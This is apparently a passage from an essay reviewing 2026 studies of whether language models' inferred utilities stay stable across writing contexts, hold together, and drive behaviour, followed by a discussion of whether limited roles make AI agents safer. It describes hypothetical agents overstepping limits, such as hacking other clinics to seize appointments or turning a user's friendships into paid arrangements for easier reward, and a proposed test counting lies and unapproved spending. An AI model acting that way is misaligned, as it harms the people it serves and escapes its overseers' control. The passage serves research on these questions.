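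Three studies from 2026 question how much these utilities mean. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, put similar choices to five models while the models were writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, or without any such task. The overall order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For a typical pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was about 2.5 times as large in one context as in another. (These ratios are not the same as exchange rates between numbers of lives, and they become unstable when a utility is near zero.)

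On the relational view, values should depend partly on context. A doctor should weigh her brother's bad back differently at home and at the clinic. But Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, and in none when writing a news article. No norm for essays or news articles justifies that difference. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the context changed the models' preferences or only their predictions of what users expected.

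Improving an option also shouldn't make a model less likely to choose it. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and had models compare every version with 30 other statements. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. With step-by-step reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 58.6% of comparisons and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 74.3%. Without it, they passed 41.3% and 54.1%. Because a single small dip counts as a failure, the test may understate the models' coherence, but its strictness doesn't explain why the smaller model did better. That result counts against the claim that coherence grows with scale.

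The most important question for safety is whether models act on these utilities. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that models' choices are coherent, with fitted utilities predicting 94.4% of new choices across seven models. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work won a competition. Language model judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, close to chance.

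Work written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models could have done better. Perhaps they didn't take the sponsor seriously, but a harmful cause did affect their work, which then won only 40.5% of comparisons with work for no stated cause. The models therefore responded to some moral cues, but the utilities inferred from their choices didn't function as goals. This makes it less likely that today's models secretly maximise those utilities, though writing tasks can't show what an agent would do with more power and time.

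### Whether roles make a system safer

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a system with a limited job can do only limited harm. A booking agent that has learned a poor reward function may give the last appointment to the wrong patient. An agent with the open-ended goal of making the clinic's patients as healthy as possible might hack into other clinics and take their appointments too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a limited system can still cause bad results but don't expect it to reliably cause unintended effects far outside its job.

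This argument combines limits on what the system can reach with limits on what its role permits. Limited reach would also restrain a maximiser, since an agent without internet access can't hack another clinic. But when an assistant can use someone's email and bank account and contact their friends, role norms have to restrain it. The argument is much stronger for limited reach than for role norms, and a general-purpose assistant is useful largely because it can reach so much.

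Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that a system whose rewards differ by context may have an incentive to change the context. If an agent can earn reward more easily in a market-pricing role than in a communal-sharing one, it could turn the man's friendships into paid arrangements one request at a time. The findings of Trhlik and colleagues also suggest that a model that behaves well as a tutor may not behave equally well as a companion, so developers would have to test it in each role.

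None of the studies described here compares role-bound systems with open-ended maximisers. Researchers could do so by giving two copies of a model the same tasks and the same access to email and money. They could tell one to get the neighbour's help by Saturday, and the other to act as a good assistant in getting it. They could then count lies to the neighbour, spending that the man hadn't approved and attempts to go beyond the task. If both copies lied equally often, the role would have added no protection beyond the limits on their access.
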